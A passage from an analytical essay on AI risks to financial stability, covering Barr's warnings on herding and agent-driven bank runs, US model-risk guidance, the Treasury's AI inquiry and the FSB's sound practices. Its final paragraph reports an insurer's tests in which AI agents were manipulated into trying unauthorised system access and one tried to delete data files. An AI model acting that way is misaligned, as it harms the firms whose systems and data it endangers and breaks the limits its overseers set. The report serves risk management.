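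Better Markets is more persuasive on incentives. As with shared suppliers, much of the harm from herding falls on others, so a fund has little reason to pay for a model that differs from its rivals'. The group agreed with Gensler that good practice at each firm is necessary but not sufficient. It wanted supervisors to monitor how similar models and strategies are across the sector and to run exercises that test many firms together.

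### Barr on trading and deposit runs

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, has extended the argument from trading firms to ordinary bank customers. He warned about AI in February 2025, shortly before he was due to step down as the Fed's head of bank supervision, in remarks covered by Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025). In Milan on 16 November 2026, he gave what he called his fourth speech devoted exclusively to AI in a year, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026).

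His view on trading was close to Gensler's. He said traders who use a small group of models with overlapping training data could react to news in similar ways, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). He added that a shared flaw in those systems, or manipulated information fed into them, could disrupt markets more widely. Gensler had experienced a harmless version of this in July 2023, when a website published an apparently AI-generated rumour that he had resigned. Few people of influence believed it, but a false report about a large bank could do far more damage if many trading models acted on it.

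Barr also said that firms did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously, so this was still mostly a warning about the future. Concern about AI was growing, and Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the contacts the Fed surveyed for its latest stability report named AI as a salient risk. But they cited cyber attacks, complicated financing for AI companies and a possible fall in share prices, so the figure doesn't show how many feared herding.

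His newer concern was AI agents, programs that can act on a customer's behalf. Banks lend out most of their deposits, so a bank can fail if too many customers withdraw their money at once. This risk is lower because most customers are slow to move their money. An agent could watch interest rates and signs of trouble all day and transfer the money itself. If thousands of agents reacted to the same sign, a run might take minutes. Large banks told the Fed that agents were already trying to act in retail accounts without proof that the customer had authorised them.

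A run of this kind does not look close. Six weeks before Barr's speech, Crosman (2026) reported in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia stood in the way. But both could weaken. Banks and technology companies are likely to remove the technical hurdles if customers want agents that can pay bills and move savings, and a customer who lets an agent move their money no longer has to overcome any inertia.

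Barr proposed safeguards that included verified consent for particular actions and technical limits on what agents can do, according to a Hong Kong report, 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026). In a run, limits on how much money an agent can move, and how fast, would probably matter more than consent checks, which would block unauthorized agents but not large numbers of authorized ones withdrawing from the same bank at once.

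## Existing rules or new ones: the Treasury inquiry and other officials' answers

Barr wanted new limits on what AI agents can do. Liang, in Orrick's account, preferred to start with the rules that banks already follow on model risk, suppliers and consumer protection, and then look for gaps. That order makes sense when nobody knows much about how firms use AI, but it works only if the existing rules cover the AI that banks are adopting. In April 2026, US regulators left generative AI out of their guidance on model risk.

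### What the existing rules ask of a bank

When Liang spoke, US banks managed model risk under guidance from April 2011. The Federal Reserve wrote it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The Treasury summarised the main steps in the notice that opened its AI inquiry, the Federal Register's *Request for Information on Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under the guidance, a bank should control how its staff develop and use models, validate and monitor those models, and compare their results with what happened. It should also validate models from outside vendors.

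Suppose a bank uses a model to predict what share of borrowers will default. Employees who did not build the model examine its assumptions and data, and a year later they check its forecasts. If the model predicted 2% and the actual rate was 4%, the bank corrects or replaces it. This works well because the model produces a number that can be compared with the outcome. A language model that summarises loan files produces no such number, so someone has to compare the summaries with the files. The Treasury also mentioned unfamiliar training data, which makes it even harder to judge whether the design is sound.

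The same three agencies issued guidance in June 2023 that a bank should investigate an outside supplier before signing a contract, manage the contract and keep monitoring the service. The bank remains responsible for obeying the law even when the supplier does the work, so it cannot simply blame the developer if a rented chatbot misleads customers.

Consumer protection law deals most directly with opacity. A lender that refuses credit must give specific and accurate reasons, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 and 2023 that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from this requirement. A fund that sells a bond does not have to explain its decision to the buyer, even if the decision came from a model nobody understands.

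All these rules apply to one firm at a time. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to consider whether several of their own models relied on the same assumptions or data, because a single error could then affect them all. The same reasoning applies across banks, but no bank can check for shared assumptions or data because it cannot see its competitors' models.

Backup plans have a similar problem. Suppose thirty banks rent a model from one supplier, and each has a written plan to move to the same second supplier if the first fails. An examiner who reviews the banks one at a time approves every plan, because the second supplier could easily take on one more customer. But when the first supplier fails, all thirty banks turn to the second at once, and it has room for only five. The examiner would have found this flaw only by comparing the plans.

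### The Treasury's inquiry

The June 2024 request for information gave Liang's department a chance to look for such gaps. In it, the Treasury listed model, operational, compliance and third-party risks under financial firms' own use of AI. It put monoculture (many firms depending on the same model), concentration and herding in a second list, among risks to "impacted entities", a broad group that included consumers, investors, regulators and the financial firms themselves.

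The three terms appear in that list alongside fraud, bias and hallucinations, and the Treasury did not explain how any of them might cause a crisis. It cited Gensler's Yale speech in a footnote instead. The notice gives far more space to explainability, discrimination and privacy.

In the notice, the Treasury also expressed less confidence in existing rules than Orrick's account of the Paris speech conveyed. It wrote that the model-risk principles "may not be applicable to certain AI models and tools" and that some financial institutions had reported that their risk management frameworks might not be adequate for emerging AI. It then asked the public whether laws, regulations or supervision needed strengthening.

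In one question about shared models, the Treasury asked how far a firm's AI models and tools were connected to those of other firms, and what benefits and risks followed. It was a good question, but no single bank could answer it fully.

The Treasury received 103 replies and published its report in December 2024. It recommended that:

- governments, regulators and firms keep working together on consistent standards for AI;
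- the authorities do further analysis of any gaps in existing regulation and of possible harm to consumers;
- financial regulators coordinate on improving risk management frameworks and clarify what they expect of firms;
- the industry and authorities share more information about AI;
- firms check each use of AI against existing law before deploying it, and repeat the check periodically.

These recommendations come from the Treasury's report. In her own press statement, Liang spoke only in general terms about consultation and understanding. Still, the report follows the order she had proposed in Paris. That process can be slow, since six months of consultation ended with a recommendation to study the gaps further.

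Liang's general method might have sped this up. In a December 2023 speech at Brookings, which did not discuss AI, she treated filling data gaps as part of dealing with weaknesses in the financial system. For AI, that could mean collecting the names of models and suppliers from many firms and looking for overlaps, an approach similar to the FSB's later indicators. This is an inference from her method, and neither summary of the Paris speech attributes such a proposal to her.

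### Other officials' proposals

Gensler doubted that even updated model-risk guidance would be enough to deal with herding. But the SEC's best-known AI proposal under him, issued in July 2023, covered conflicts of interest that arise when brokers and investment advisers use predictive data analytics, including AI. For example, if a trading app learned which notifications make customers trade more, and sent them because the broker earns money from each trade, the rule would have required the broker to deal with that conflict. It would not have addressed the herding that can result when several funds without such conflicts use the same flawed model.

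A 2022 SEC proposal came closer to addressing Liang's concern about suppliers. It would have required investment advisers to investigate certain service providers before outsourcing work to them, and to check third-party models periodically. This proposal too would have worked firm by firm. The SEC withdrew both proposals in June 2025, after Gensler had left. He had argued more strongly than the other officials for system-wide policy, but the SEC adopted no rule against AI herding during his tenure.

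In *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen*, Yellen began with the same point as Liang, that the authorities were "not starting from scratch". She cited model-risk guidance and third-party risk management as tools they already had. But she named concentration among vendors of models, data and cloud services as a possible risk, and suggested scenario analysis, in which firms and regulators work through imagined future events to find weaknesses.

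A scenario exercise suits the problem of the thirty banks well. A regulator could ask all of them what they would do if their main AI supplier went offline for three days, then combine the answers and might find that the second supplier did not have enough capacity for them all. It could also give ten funds the same invented news and see how many of their models responded by selling. That test would reveal common behaviour even if the funds did not know that they shared a model. Yellen did not go into this detail. A scenario exercise also tests only the failures that somebody has imagined, and it does not oblige anyone to change supplier.

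Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, focused more on who is accountable for a failure. At the same FSOC conference, he said that AI could be a tool or a weapon, and that the lack of a clear accountability model made the threats to financial stability worse, according to the OCC (2024). He pointed to cloud computing as a model. Cloud companies and their customers divide responsibility for operations, maintenance and security according to the service the customer buys, and Banking Dive quotes Hsu as saying that "a similar framework could be developed for AI". He suggested that the US AI Safety Institute, then a new government body, could develop it with its consortium of more than 280 organisations.

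Such an agreement could settle, for example, whether a developer must warn a bank before changing the model behind its fraud screening. That would help small banks most, because they have little bargaining power. But clearer responsibilities would not reduce the number of banks that depend on one developer, and a common model could make them all sell at once even if every party followed the agreement.

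The European Union and the United Kingdom have gone further by overseeing some suppliers directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets European authorities designate technology suppliers as critical to finance, demand information from them, inspect them and recommend changes. The first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer. In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and financial regulators can then set resilience rules for them. Those rules took effect in January 2025.

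American banking agencies also have some power of this kind. The Bank Service Company Act lets them examine companies that perform certain services for banks, but it does not cover the work those companies do for hedge funds or insurers.

Direct oversight is the strongest answer to supplier concentration, because an authority that inspects a cloud company can ask about all its financial customers at once. The authority can also ask the second supplier in the example how many banks it could take on in an emergency. Direct oversight is much weaker against herding, which can happen without an outage or a shared supplier.

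### American policy in 2026

The Treasury under Scott Bessent, Yellen's successor, has put more emphasis on encouraging AI adoption. In an announcement of the Treasury's AI initiative, reposted by Compliance Alliance, Bessent called leadership in AI adoption "a crucial component of economic security" and spoke of "optimizing regulation" to support growth. The Treasury also addressed risk in the announcement, saying that governance and supervision had to evolve along with the technology. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026) reports that its fourth roundtable, on 19 May, dealt with financial stability and economic security. Banks, asset managers, insurers, technology firms and regulators attended.

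The change in model-risk guidance matters more for Liang's position. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance, which banks and their service providers had relied on heavily, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new version still covers development, validation, monitoring and governance, as well as products from outside vendors. But the OCC bulletin that announced it, *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

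The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A machine-learning system that estimates a borrower's chance of default seems to fit this definition, so the guidance should still help with much of the older AI that banks use. A language model that reads the same borrower's documents and drafts a recommendation is outside the guidance, even if the loan officer relies on the draft more than on the estimate.

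The guidance is also less strict in other ways. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too. They also say that failure to comply will not lead to supervisory criticism, so an examiner has little basis to act against a bank that ignores the guidance unless the bank has also broken a law or taken unsafe risks.

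There is a reasonable case for leaving generative AI out, because validation methods that compare forecasts with outcomes do not suit a system that writes text. Forcing banks to apply them could create a lot of paperwork without making them much safer. The agencies also said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. It would cover much the same questions that Liang's department asked in June 2024.

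Banks are already using AI without waiting for the answers. In June 2026, the FSB described a large international bank that had built an AI agent to look for new fraud patterns and propose rules to catch them. The agent helped create or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20% year on year in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year. The bank's fraud team approves every rule, which is a sensible safeguard, but an agent that shapes most of a bank's card fraud defences is already important enough to need careful checking.

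Liang's other two sets of rules still apply to generative AI. The supplier guidance is especially relevant because banks usually rent these models, but it mainly covers whether the supplier is sound and the contract is good. Model-risk guidance was meant to help banks check whether a model's output was right, and American banks now have to look elsewhere for that help with generative AI.

### The FSB's sound practices

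One place they can look is the FSB, where Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, was in charge of the project. She also chairs the FSB's committee on supervisory and regulatory cooperation, a different committee from the one Liang led. The GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, addressed its comments on the draft to Bowman's committee. In *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, Bowman (2026) described the planned report as an American contribution to the G20. Within two months, the Fed excluded generative AI from its own guidance but helped to draft international advice that covers it.

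The FSB published that draft, which lists 12 practices for financial firms of all kinds, on 10 June 2026. Four cover organisation-wide governance, such as the board's role in setting limits on AI. The other eight cover individual AI systems, from the first risk assessment through data, testing and human oversight to security and suppliers. All 12 are voluntary, and firms can apply them lightly to small or harmless uses.

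The draft is most useful on opaque models, which are the hardest to validate with the old approach. The FSB describes an insurer that rents a language model to help staff process claims, although the vendor admits that it does not fully understand how the model reaches its answers. The insurer therefore uses controls that limit the harm a wrong answer can do, though they do not make the model explainable. It gives the model its own insurance documents to narrow the range of answers, lets only some of the claims staff use it, has qualified people check the output before anyone uses it, and sends none of the output directly to customers. Wider use depends on further tests.

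The FSB applies similar thinking to suppliers. Some international banks ask vendors for standard disclosures about their AI and read release notes to catch unapproved AI features. If a vendor discloses too little, a bank can test the system more thoroughly, restrict it to minor tasks or decide not to use it. The FSB also mentions a British document that divides responsibility for AI between suppliers and financial firms, much as Hsu had proposed two years earlier.

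The draft is weaker on shared risk. The FSB warns of herding, but none of the 12 practices mentions it. The practice on suppliers does mention concentration. Under it, each firm would record its own exposure and plan how to stop using a supplier, perhaps by naming an alternative or doing the work by hand, but many banks could follow this advice and still choose the same alternative.

The FSB encourages joint scenario tests and exercises with AI suppliers across the sector, which could expose that mistake. It also notes that suppliers under direct oversight in some jurisdictions may have to take part in joint exercises. Where no authority can require suppliers to take part, they have less reason to reveal that they could not cope with their customers' emergency plans.

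The FSB published the final version on 15 October 2026, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). It kept the 12 voluntary practices and added material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and suppliers. In one of its cases, a large life insurer tested AI agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.
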